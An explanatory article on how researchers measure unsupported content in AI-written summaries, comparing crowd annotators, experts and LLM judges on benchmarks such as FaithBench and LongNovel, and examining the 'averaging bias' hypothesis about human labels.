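The stories were 32 amateur pieces from Reddit, averaging 767 words. They were obscure enough that the models' training data probably contained no summaries of them. Three models summarised each story in about a paragraph. The judges had to decide whether a summary misrepresented the story or added unsupported details, and to ignore general comments about themes.

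The researchers ruled out Mechanical Turk after a trial run in which its workers accepted 97% of the summaries. Workers from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, accepted 64%, and the researchers themselves accepted 45%. The trial seems to have covered only the 33 summaries by the older models, because the 64% and 45% figures also appear in the results for that subset. Even with so few summaries, the gap between the Mechanical Turk workers and the researchers is far too wide to be due to chance.

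Subbiah and colleagues then compared three protocols:

- Three Upwork annotators, who had passed a short test, judged every sentence and explained each objection. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole. They discussed every disagreement until all three gave the same answer, which took about ten hours in total.
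- Three other Upwork workers judged each summary with help from GPT-4, which had listed possible errors. The workers wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion before they gave a verdict.

If all three annotators had rejected the same sentence, the researchers called the summary easy. If only two had, they called it hard.

| Protocol | Unit judged | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries rejected (of 96) | Easy ones rejected (of 14) | Hard ones rejected (of 21) |
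|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Experts | Whole summary | 0.27 | 43 | 13 | 11 |
| Workers helped by GPT-4 | Whole summary | 0.23 | 65 | 13 | 16 |

The experts and the assisted workers both caught 93% of the easy cases. On the hard ones, the experts caught 52% and the assisted workers 76%. But the assisted workers rejected 68% of all summaries, and rejecting that share at random would have caught about 14 of the 21 hard cases. The experts rejected 45% of all summaries. Each group's rejection rate on the hard cases was therefore only about eight points higher than its overall rejection rate.

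The kappas are not directly comparable, because the annotators judged sentences and the other two groups judged whole summaries. The experts' kappa also describes their answers before discussion, when all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

The annotators' kappa of 0.85 is surprisingly high given how often they split two to one. With roughly 500 sentences in the dataset, kappa would have been about 0.74 if each rejected summary had contained one rejected sentence and the annotators had agreed about everything else. They could also mark a sentence as commentary, and easy agreement about that label may have raised kappa.

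### An easy error and a hard one

In one story, Daniel wakes up under a bright light, hears his father talking to doctors and police, and decides to stay quiet. In the summary, he agrees to go to rehab and falls asleep again. All three groups noticed this error, since a reader who remembers the scene knows that Daniel said nothing.

In another story, a woman approaches a man, who tells her that he has a husband and is completely devoted to him. The husband then says, "Get lost, Karen". According to the summary, she is "turned down by a gay man who calls her a Karen". This merges the two speakers into one, an error that only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught. The summary gets the outcome right, so a reader who remembers that a couple sent the woman away will find nothing odd in it. Subbiah and colleagues found that errors that are easy to catch mostly concern the main events, while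 hard ones tend to be small details such as a wrong pronoun.

GPT-4's suggestions also misled people. The instructions required GPT-4 to name a possible error in every summary, even if there was none. One summary describes the character Hope as the victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was wrong because the curse was aimed at her father, and the workers accepted this. But Hope has to live under the curse and complains that it was put on her too, so the summary is right.

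### How the researchers settled on a final label

Subbiah and colleagues counted a summary as unsupported if either the annotators or the experts had rejected it, which gave 54 summaries. The assisted workers had rejected another 21. The researchers reviewed these objections and upheld six, bringing the total to 60 of 96 summaries, or 62.5%.

The annotators found 58% of the summaries that these merged labels marked as unsupported, the experts 72% and the assisted workers 83%. The annotators had the highest kappa but missed the most unsupported summaries. The experts discussed every summary and still accepted 11 that the annotators rejected.

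Some errors probably escaped all three groups. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for errors. The annotators rejected 35 summaries, the experts rejected 43, and 24 were on both lists, so the estimated total is

35 × 43 / 24 ≈ 63

The two groups together had found 54 errors, so this estimate implies that they missed about nine. The assisted workers found six more, which fits the estimate well. But the method assumes that every error is equally easy to catch and that the two groups search independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to catch, the two lists overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate is too low.

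The merged labels can also be too strict, because the rule keeps any false alarm that the annotators or experts raised. In one case, a terrier believes that his name is Tomorrow because a girl he loves always says "I'll see you tomorrow". The experts rejected a summary that calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", because a reader can infer that it isn't his real name. Another reader could accept the summary, since the dog thinks of himself that way.

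A study that used only the annotators would have reported that 36% of the summaries were unsupported, and an excellent kappa would have supported that figure. Reports of an error rate therefore need to name the protocol used to measure it. The percentages don't apply to news, because fiction often hints at what a news article would state outright.

### Hard cases chosen by machine

FaithBench, the dataset with separate labels for "benign" and "questionable" content, also concentrates on difficult summaries. Bao and colleagues ran five automatic detectors on summaries by ten language models and selected source passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing passages with stray captions or advertisements, they had 750 summaries of 75 passages. They also dropped passages that required knowledge of European sports terms, which removed some disagreements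 like the one over the golfer's green jackets.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting unsupported content, marked the doubtful passages in each summary and explained their objections. Two or three of them judged each summary. They discussed their disagreements but could keep their original labels if they were confident. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.75 for the clear cases and 0.68 when "benign" was included as a third class.

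The detectors did badly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported summaries that a detector flags and the share of supported ones that it passes. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector, RAGAS, scored 62.3%. In this test, it used GPT-4o to split each summary into claims and check them one at a time. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries.

Part of this failure follows from how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. If three of five detectors accept a summary and two reject it, either three or two are right, so their average accuracy on it can only be 60% or 40%. GPT-4o was one of the five. But OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini were not used in the selection and scored only 61.2% and 58.9% with the same prompt, so the summaries must be difficult for other judges too.

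### Why agreement was so high on novels

*LongNovel* (2026) reports much better agreement on what looks like a harder task. Its 600 test summaries cover stretches of novels between about 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Two researchers in language processing checked 204 of them, and their agreement on whether a summary contained an error was 0.902. Kappa for specific kinds of error ranged from 0.82 for events in the wrong order to 1.00 for wrong numbers and three other kinds.

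The two researchers judged the summaries in pairs, one with errors and one without. If they knew this, as they probably did, they only had to decide which of the two was worse, which is easier than judging each summary alone. In a standard model of perception, each summary gives the judge an impression of how doubtful it is, and these impressions vary at random around an average that is higher for unsupported summaries. A judge who is right about 90% of single summaries will then choose correctly in about 96.5% of pairs. Under the earlier formula for balanced sets, κ = (2*p* − 1)², kappa between two such judges rises from 0.64 to about 0.86 with no change in their ability.

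The errors were also easier to notice. The researchers produced many of the summaries by having a language model rewrite a correct one and insert errors of one, two or three kinds. A judge who has both versions can compare them, find the altered passage and check only that passage against the novel. A summary with several errors also gives a judge more chances to notice one. If a judge has a 60% chance of noticing any one error, the chance of noticing at least one of three is 94%.

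Finally, the researchers used the pairs to help filter out ambiguous cases, which were the main source of disagreement in FaithBench. The high kappas show that two careful people agree about clear errors when they can compare two versions, but an editor checking a single summary has no correct version to compare it with.

### How an LLM judge works

In their simplest prompt, Subbiah and colleagues told the LLM judge that it was an expert evaluator and that a consistent summary should not misrepresent details or make things up. They then gave it the story and the summary and asked it to answer yes or no to whether all the information in the summary was consistent with the story. In another version, they asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. In a third approach, one model broke the summary into claims and another checked each claim.

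Researchers validate a judge by running it on summaries that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match theirs. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this for four datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for two OpenAI models with the same prompt and for HHEM, a small detector built by Vectara.

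| Judge | AggreFact (news, older programs) | RAGTruth (summaries) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |

Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries in FaithBench, whereas Bao and colleagues had counted the benign ones as supported and the questionable ones as unsupported. In Bao and colleagues' test, a prompt developed by Google did worse than a simpler one with every OpenAI model they tried. When Tamber and colleagues ran a version of Google's prompt on the narrower set, it did better, and raised o3-mini to 68.8%. The choice of which labels to count, like the choice between judging support and judging truth, can change how good a prompt looks.

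Human-annotated examples helped the judge much more than a change of prompt did. Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the passages that people had marked. This raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84%. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. FaithJudge works only for articles that already have human annotations, so it can compare new models on a fixed set of articles but can't check headlines for new ones.

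Long texts are still difficult for more recent judges. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy of 78.5% on the shortest texts and 74% on the longest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67%, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83%. The longest group had only 100 summaries, so the 95% intervals are wide (65% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek). GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the misordered events. The two researchers also agreed least on misordered events.

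Checking a summary piece by piece sometimes gave worse results. When the researchers split each summary into short segments and rejected it if any segment failed, the score of an older model, DeepSeek-v3, fell from 68% to 51% on the second-longest texts. They attribute this to small errors that accumulate over many decisions.

The same problem affects judges that work sentence by sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared LLM judges with one human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. If a judge had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported sentence, independently of the others, about 41% of fully supported five-sentence summaries would fail the all-or-nothing rule.

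Adding more model judges has helped less than adding more crowd workers would if the workers' mistakes were independent. In *LongNovel*, a majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude scored higher than DeepSeek alone on the shortest texts (82% against 78.5%), but no higher on the two groups of longest texts. Tamber and colleagues tried majority votes with FaithJudge on FaithBench, and these scored about 80% to 81%, while o3-mini alone scored 84%.

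People also disagree with each other, so a fairer test is to compare a judge's agreement with people to their agreement with one another. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) applied this test to meeting summaries, with two annotators and an LLM judge labelling 741 facts. On whether a summary covered the important facts, the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.76 and 0.71, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. On whether the meeting supported a fact, the kappas were 0.62 and 0.57, lower than the agreement between the annotators.

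### Current rates of unsupported content

The most widely cited rates come from Vectara's leaderboard, which has language models summarise a fixed set of articles and uses HHEM to count the summaries with unsupported content. A copy on Ecosyste.ms dated August 12, 2025, lists several models with rates below 1%. According to Tamber and colleagues, the articles had a median length of only about 217 words.

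Vectara has since introduced a harder, private dataset. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, it contains more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, the judge is HHEM-2.3, and the last update was in May 2026. The 2026 figures below come from CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*.

| Model | Dataset and judge | Date | Summaries flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Old, HHEM-2.1 | August 2025 | 0.7 |
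| o3-mini, high reasoning | Old, HHEM-2.1 | August 2025 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | New, HHEM-2.3 | Mid-2026 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | New, HHEM-2.3 | Mid-2026 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | New, HHEM-2.3 | Mid-2026 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | New, HHEM-2.3 | Mid-2026 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | New, HHEM-2.3 | Mid-2026 | 10.4 |

The texts are longer and harder and the judge has changed, so the newer models almost certainly haven't become ten times worse at summarising. A rate such as 9.3% therefore describes one model on one dataset according to one judge, and small differences between models deserve caution. With 7,700 articles, the gap of 0.7 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two rates are independent.

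The judge's mistakes could affect the reported rate more than chance does. Suppose that HHEM catches 60% of unsupported summaries and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones. The formula for recovering the true rate would then turn a reported 9.3% into about 11%. If HHEM instead caught 80% and wrongly flagged 8%, the true rate would be about 2%. Outsiders can't label a sample to check which is closer, because the articles are private. Keeping them private does make it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

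Vectara also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI systems that answer from a customer's documents, and one of its own models came fifth on the 2025 list. But Vectara researchers took part in both studies that exposed HHEM's weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with the ranking from FaithBench's human labels and found 16 of the 45 pairs in the opposite order, against six when they used FaithJudge.

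### The case for replacing crowd workers

The plainest argument for using an LLM judge is that it saves time. The experts in the story study needed about ten hours for 96 summaries. At that pace, checking 7,700 summaries would take about 800 hours for each model on the leaderboard. An LLM judge can check the summaries quickly, apply the same prompt to each one, and repeat the check whenever a new model comes out.

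Crowd workers may also be poor judges. Mechanical Turk workers accepted nearly everything in Subbiah and colleagues' trial, and some crowd workers now use language models themselves. The kappa of 0.16 in Kryściński and colleagues' small experiment is consistent with workers being right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did better, scoring 80% to 85% on three of the four datasets, but it judged different texts and units.

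Models used as judges may also be less biased towards their own output than feared. When Tamber and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, it flagged 29 of o3-mini's answers and 31 of its own, ranking o3-mini first and itself second. Two other judges, one of them o3-mini, ranked Gemini first.

### The case against

LLM judges often miss the errors that crowd workers miss. In the merged story labels, an unsupported summary is easy if all three groups rejected it. With the simple yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4 caught 55% of the easy summaries and 25% of the hard ones. When asked to reason first, it caught 20% and 2.5%. Newer judges would presumably do better, but summarizers have improved too, and Subbiah and colleagues found that newer summarizers made fewer easy errors and more hard ones.

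A judge may also misunderstand a text in the same way as the model that summarised it, and so accept the error. In one of the stories, the narrator visits the grave of a mother who was cruel in life, and the mother's voice hurls insults. The narrator laughs and says that the mother can't hurt anyone now. Summaries by two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model presented the conversation as affectionate or comforting.

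Researchers use LLM judges because people overlook errors, but they test the judges against labels from people. A judge therefore loses points for finding an error that the labelers missed.

The story summaries show how large this effect can be. Assume that the merged labels are correct and that a perfect judge rejects exactly those 60 summaries. Now score it against the annotators' labels alone, as most studies would. It agrees with all 35 of the annotators' rejections, but its other 25 count as false alarms, so it passes only 36 of the 61 summaries that the annotators accepted. Its balanced accuracy is

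(35/35 + 36/61) / 2 ≈ 80%

A judge that copied the annotators, including every error they overlooked, would score 100%.

Correcting the judge's error rate with the same labels makes the result worse. The perfect judge reports that 62.5% of the summaries are unsupported. Measured against the annotators, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 36/61, or 0.59. The formula for recovering the true rate then gives

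(0.625 + 0.59 − 1) / (1 + 0.59 − 1) ≈ 0.365

which is the annotators' own 36.5%. The correction has replaced the right answer with the wrong one, because it treats the labels as the truth.

Flawed labels can also make a mediocre judge seem as accurate as an expert. The best automatic method in Subbiah and colleagues' study had GPT-4 check claims one at a time. Measured against the annotators' labels, it scored 67.1%, close to the experts' 68.7%. Against the merged labels, it scored 65.3% and the experts 85.8%. The second comparison inflates the experts' score because the merged labels include all their objections, so none can count as a false alarm.

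A related objection applies to FaithJudge, whose examples and test labels come from the same annotators. Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistakes among those annotations, and a judge that learns an annotator's mistake from nine examples is marked correct for repeating it on the tenth. In *LongNovel*, language models produced many of the original labels, and people checked only about a third of the test set.

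People can partly fix this by rechecking the summaries on which the judge and the labels disagree. This can recover errors that the first annotators missed, such as the six that the assisted workers found. But the reviewers have to require evidence from the text, since they rejected 15 of the 21 additional objections in that case. The review also favours the judge, because labels can only change towards the judge's answer, and it misses errors that both the judge and the annotators overlooked. To estimate how many of those remain, researchers also have to recheck a random sample of the summaries that both accepted.

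## Whether people apply the all-or-nothing rule

Researchers who test LLM judges against human labels usually assume that the labels follow the all-or-nothing rule, under which one unsupported statement fails the whole output. But a person might notice an unsupported sentence and pass the summary anyway because the rest is supported. Huajian Zhang, Yiyang Feng and Jiawei Zhou hypothesize in *Averaging Bias* that people often call a summary supported when most of its sentences are.

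In their example, only the last of a summary's three sentences is unsupported, so the sentence labels are 1, 1 and 0. The rule gives the summary the lowest label, 0. The mean is 0.67, and a person who judges by overall impression may well answer "supported".

The researchers conclude that human labels behave more like the mean than the minimum. They found errors in summaries labelled as supported, but they haven't shown that averaging led to these wrong labels, partly because few of the labels came from people who had judged a whole summary at once.

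### The argument from correlations

The researchers had one label per summary and needed labels for the sentences, so they asked five LLM judges, open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to mark each sentence 0 or 1. Their argument has four steps:

1. If people follow the rule, a summary's human label is the minimum of its true sentence labels.
2. The LLM judge's sentence labels are close to the true ones.
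3. The minimum of the judge's labels should therefore correlate with the human label more strongly than their mean does.
4. If the mean correlates at least as strongly as the minimum, people did not follow the rule.

The second step is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, which affect the minimum more than the mean. If a judge wrongly rejects one sentence of a fully supported ten-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, but the mean drops only from 1 to 0.9. A poor judge could therefore make the mean look better than the minimum even if people always followed the rule.

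The next table shows how this happens for three-sentence summaries when people make no mistakes and each sentence independently has a 75% chance of being supported. The table's values follow from the formulas in *Averaging Bias*.

| Judge's error rate per sentence | Correlation of the minimum with the human label | Correlation of the mean with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
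| 20% | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The two correlations cross when the judge's error rate is just under 18%. Below that threshold, a higher correlation for the mean can't come from the judge's mistakes alone, so it is evidence that people don't apply the all-or-nothing rule. The researchers calculated this threshold for each benchmark. To estimate the judges' error rates, one annotator from the team labelled every sentence in 25 summaries per benchmark.

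On AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, the judges disagreed with the annotator on 12% to 16% of sentences, below the threshold of 17.5%. On AggreFact-Other, which consists mostly of generated answers to questions, they disagreed on 14% to 29%, below the threshold of 32.2%. In the appendix, all five confidence intervals for AggreFact-CNN and three of the five for AggreFact-Other extend above the thresholds, although the main text claims that the intervals lie below them. The AggreFact-Other estimates are also based on only 28 sentences, because the annotator set aside more than half of the sample as unclear or as fragments.

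### What the threshold assumes

The proof in the appendix assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent. Real mistakes probably aren't, since a judge that misunderstands an article may get several sentences of the same summary wrong. This would make the test more cautious, because the same number of mistakes would fall in fewer summaries and affect the minimum less. In the three-sentence example, a judge that gets 17.5% of summaries completely wrong and the rest right leaves the minimum with a correlation of 0.85 and the mean with 0.44. However, the five judges may tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

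A more damaging assumption is that sentences are independent, so that one unsupported sentence doesn't make another more likely. By the researchers' formula, a threshold of 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN implies that about three-quarters of the sentences were supported. If they were independent, roughly 56% of three-sentence summaries would mix supported and unsupported sentences, but the annotator found a mixture in only 28%. Unsupported sentences evidently cluster, so that some summaries contain nothing else and many contain none.

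The threshold is lower when unsupported sentences cluster in the same summaries. Suppose 56% of three-sentence summaries are fully supported, 28% have one unsupported sentence and 16% have three. About three-quarters of all sentences are still supported, but the two correlations now cross at an error rate of about 9.5%. All five judges had higher error rates than that on AggreFact-CNN. With summaries like these, the mean could have the higher correlation even if every human label followed the all-or-nothing rule.

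For the other two benchmarks, DiverSumm and HaluEval, the formula gives no threshold below 50%, so the researchers treat any judge that does better than guessing as good enough. There is no threshold only because the summaries differ in length. If they were all the same length, the minimum would always start to do worse than the mean before the error rate reached 50%. When lengths vary, short summaries pass more often under the model, both by the human label and by the minimum, which strengthens the correlation between the two. In HaluEval, though, the unsupported summaries are shorter, averaging 3.4 sentences versus 3.8 for the supported ones.

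### The results and where the labels came from

The table shows how many of the five judges gave a higher correlation for the mean, and gives the figures for the largest, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Examples | Mean fits better for | Qwen3-32B: minimum | Qwen3-32B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 judges | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
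| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The clearest result is on HaluEval, but no person judged its summaries. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 published summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and labelled them correct. They then had ChatGPT write a plausible but false version of each and labelled those incorrect. The appendix to *Averaging Bias* describes this procedure and notes that some of the published summaries contain links and teasers for other stories. When a judge rejects such a sentence, the minimum sentence score falls to 0, but the summary is still labelled "correct". HaluEval is in effect a control experiment, showing that the mean can outperform the minimum even without human judges who might be averaging.

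On AggreFact-Other, the researchers also tried the maximum, which passes an output if even one sentence is supported. They included it as a check because nobody would judge that way. They report that it fits consistently worse, but in their table it fits better than both the minimum and the mean for two of the five judges. The many fragments may explain this, since the judges see each sentence on its own and are instructed to reject it when in doubt. The result also depends on the measure, since the minimum fits better than the mean for four of the five judges when they give probabilities and the researchers correlate ranks.

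Many of the remaining labels began as judgements of parts of a summary. In AggreFact-CNN, 300 summaries come from a dataset in which annotators marked individual words, and 250 from one in which they judged sentences. DiverSumm comes from *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024). It has human labels for 3,138 of its 4,686 sentences, so much of it could be compared directly, without an LLM judge. But the dataset excludes some examples in which the sentence labels didn't match the summary label, and those are the ones that could have revealed averaging.

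Excluding HaluEval, only about 580 of the 2,224 examples clearly began as ratings of whole summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmarks converted these ratings to yes-or-no labels by counting only a 5 as supported. For 399 of the summaries, every annotator had to give a 5. An annotator who considers one unsupported sentence minor might give the summary a 4, and the conversion would still label it unsupported, as the all-or-nothing rule requires.

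### Errors in summaries that had passed

To look for errors directly, the researchers also selected summaries labeled "supported" in which all five judges had rejected the same sentence. An annotator checked up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark against the source.

| Benchmark | Passed summaries with such a sentence (%) | Sentences checked | Unsupported | Supported | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
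| AggreFact-CNN | 2 | 13 | 10 (77%) | 3 | 0 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40 | 28 | 22 (79%) | 0 | 6 |
| DiverSumm | 7 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 | 3 |
| HaluEval | 14 | 27 | 24 (89%) | 1 | 2 |

Some of these errors are serious. One summary says Barcelona are six points clear, but the article says the manager is six games away from the title. Others are trivial, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which an annotator may not have considered a claim.

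The percentages are rough because they come from so few sentences. For 10 out of 13, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 92%, and for 5 out of 10, from 24% to 76%. On AggreFact-CNN, the review exposed errors in only one or two of every hundred passed summaries (77% of the 2% in the first column). More of them probably contain errors, because an error counted only if all five judges caught it.

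*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), an earlier study with a less strict filter, found more errors. It examined 101 summaries from the AggreFact collection that were labeled "consistent" but that GPT-4 had rejected. In 80 of them, GPT-4 had fully or partly identified a real error, so at least 6% of the labels were wrong.

Labels can also be too strict, the opposite of what averaging would produce. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and rechecked those where language models gave well-argued objections to the label. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. Correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases changed their AggreFact-CNN sample from 47 supported and 47 unsupported examples to 62 supported and 21 unsupported, so at least 15 of the original labels had been too strict. The requirement that every annotator give a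 5 may explain some of these errors.

### Averaging or overlooking

When annotators pass a summary that contains an unsupported sentence, they may have missed the sentence rather than ignored the rule. Annotators who follow the rule faithfully but notice each unsupported sentence only 60% of the time would pass 40% of summaries with one unsupported sentence but only about 6% of those with three, which looks just like averaging. The proof in *Averaging Bias* doesn't cover such annotators, because it assumes that the human label depends only on how many sentences are supported.

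The size of the correlations also suggests that something besides averaging affects the labels. If people followed the all-or-nothing rule and the judges made as many mistakes as estimated, the researchers' model predicts a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.64 between the minimum and the labels on AggreFact-CNN. The actual correlations were 0.20 to 0.39. Perfect averaging wouldn't explain this either, since the labels should then correlate with the mean at about 0.5 or more. Overlooked errors and differing standards could weaken the correlations with both the minimum and the mean.

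A better test would have the same people judge a summary as a whole and later judge its sentences one at a time. If they pass the summary but later reject one of its sentences, they were being lenient. If they accept an unsupported sentence both times, they either missed the error or disagree that it is one. Subbiah and colleagues' study of short stories comes close, although it used different people for each task. The experts who judged whole summaries rejected more of them than the annotators who went sentence by sentence.

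### How a small gap can hide a large bias

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the minimum and the mean fit the labels almost equally well. The researchers argue that this doesn't show that the labels follow the all-or-nothing rule. To support this, they ran a simulation, generating sentence labels in the proportions they had found by hand. A simulated person applied the rule to some summaries and passed the others if at least half of their sentences were supported.

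Even with a perfect judge, the correlations for the minimum and the mean differed by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels came from averaging. On DiverSumm, they were equal when 40% of the labels did. Labels that follow the all-or-nothing rule favour the minimum and averaged labels favour the mean, so the two effects can cancel out when the labels are mixed.

As the simulation shows, a small gap can't rule out averaging. But clustered errors can also produce a small gap without any averaging, so the gap is poor evidence either way. Averaging also changes fewer labels than its frequency suggests, because it gives the same answer as the all-or-nothing rule when a summary is entirely supported or entirely unsupported. If 28% of summaries are mixed, as in the AggreFact-CNN sample, averaging on 60% of summaries changes at most 17% of the labels.

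### A headline with three claims

The main test left out single-sentence outputs, for which the minimum and the mean are the same number. Headlines nearly always fall into this group, but a headline can contain several claims. Take the invented article about the port authority that laid off 1,970 dockworkers on Monday after grain shipments fell, and the headline "Port lays off 1,970 dockworkers Monday after union talks fail":

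| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The port laid off 1,970 dockworkers. | 1 |
| The layoffs happened on Monday. | 1 |
| They followed failed talks with a union. | 0 |

The minimum is 0, so the headline fails under the all-or-nothing rule. But the mean is 0.67, and a worker who finds the port, the number and the day in the article may answer "supported".

The mean also depends on how finely someone divides the headline into claims. If the first claim becomes three (there were layoffs, they affected dockworkers, and there were 1,970 of them), four of five claims are supported and the mean rises to 0.80, while the minimum stays at 0. A worker who considers newsworthiness might weigh the claims differently, since the failed talks make this headline interesting.

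To test for averaging within sentences, the researchers took 10,270 sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, whose annotators had judged each sentence separately. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and the five judges checked every claim. The mean fitted the human labels better for all five judges, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench.

This test is closer to headline work than the main test, and here people did give one verdict on several claims. But the researchers didn't measure how often the judges were wrong about single claims or calculate a threshold, so judge error could again explain the lead. Claims from the same sentence are also closely connected, so if a sentence names the wrong company, every claim about that company may fail.

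All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in TofuEval and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. An annotator checked only ten of these rejected sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four and five, respectively. If the same share of the other rejected sentences had errors, around 5% of passed sentences would contain an unsupported claim. One sentence gives the number of a city resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another describes a vote as unanimous when the transcript has only "the ayes have it". Single wrong details are easy to miss in headlines too.

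### What it would mean for automatic checkers

*Averaging Bias* warns that if people average when they label instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule, ranking checkers by agreement with those labels can place a checker that also averages above one that applies the rule properly.

Suppose that 60 of 100 summaries are fully supported, 30 are mixed, with one unsupported sentence out of three, and 10 are entirely unsupported. A strict checker passes only the 60 fully supported summaries, while a lenient one also passes the 30 mixed ones. If people pass all 90, the lenient checker agrees with them on all 100 summaries and the strict one on 70. If people pass only six of the mixed summaries, the strict checker agrees with them on 94 and the lenient one on 76. The lenient checker scores higher only when people pass more than half of the mixed summaries, and nothing in the study shows that they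 do. But when two checkers are almost equally good, a much weaker bias in people's judgments could decide which ranks higher.

Some checkers average sentence scores instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes one that finds the best supporting article sentence for each summary sentence, scores how well the first entails the second, and takes the mean of the scores. In the paper's example, scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 give a mean of 0.67, although the third sentence has no support. Whether this summary passes depends on the user's cutoff.

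Seo and colleagues showed that wrong and ambiguous labels can change a ranking. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking facts, ranked second of nine before they cleaned up the labels and fifth afterwards. The corrections went in both directions, so the change in rank doesn't show that averaging was the problem. Other comparisons of checkers assume that the labels are accurate. *Verify with Caution* (2025), for example, lists among its limitations that it assumes highly accurate human annotations with little ambiguity.

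The researchers also warn that models trained on such labels may learn the same bias. This is plausible, because a classifier trained on summaries that passed despite one bad sentence is likely to pass similar ones. A headline filter like the one Matsumaru and colleagues built could then leave headlines with a single wrong detail in the training data. The researchers ran no training experiment, however, so the size of the effect is unknown.

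### Asking about one sentence at a time

One remedy is to ask workers about each sentence separately, as Falke and colleagues did. The researchers can then apply the all-or-nothing rule themselves.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) used this approach to test QAGS, an automatic checker. For each summary, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the whole article and one summary sentence at a time, answered yes or no, and briefly explained each answer. Each worker earned up to $1 per summary, including an 85-cent bonus for passing checks such as control sentences copied from the article.

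Wang and colleagues took the majority answer for each sentence and then averaged across sentences, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0.67. This moves the averaging from the workers to the researchers. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure how much of a summary is supported, and later benchmarks could still apply the all-or-nothing rule because the sentence labels were available. Agreement among workers was modest, with an alpha of 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum.

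FRANK is a collection of 2,250 summaries from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). Three workers judged each sentence in the context of the full summary. Workers who found a sentence wrong also chose the type of error, such as a wrong person, a wrong time or a pronoun that refers to nobody. Workers had to score at least 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them with altered sentences during the job.

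Pagnoni and colleagues counted a summary as incorrect if most workers found an error in at least one sentence, and by that rule 60% of the summaries were incorrect. They used the average of the sentence labels only as a score for comparing automatic checkers. Kappa was 0.58 between the workers and 0.86 between their majority vote and an expert. In a pilot study, ratings of full summaries had produced lower agreement.

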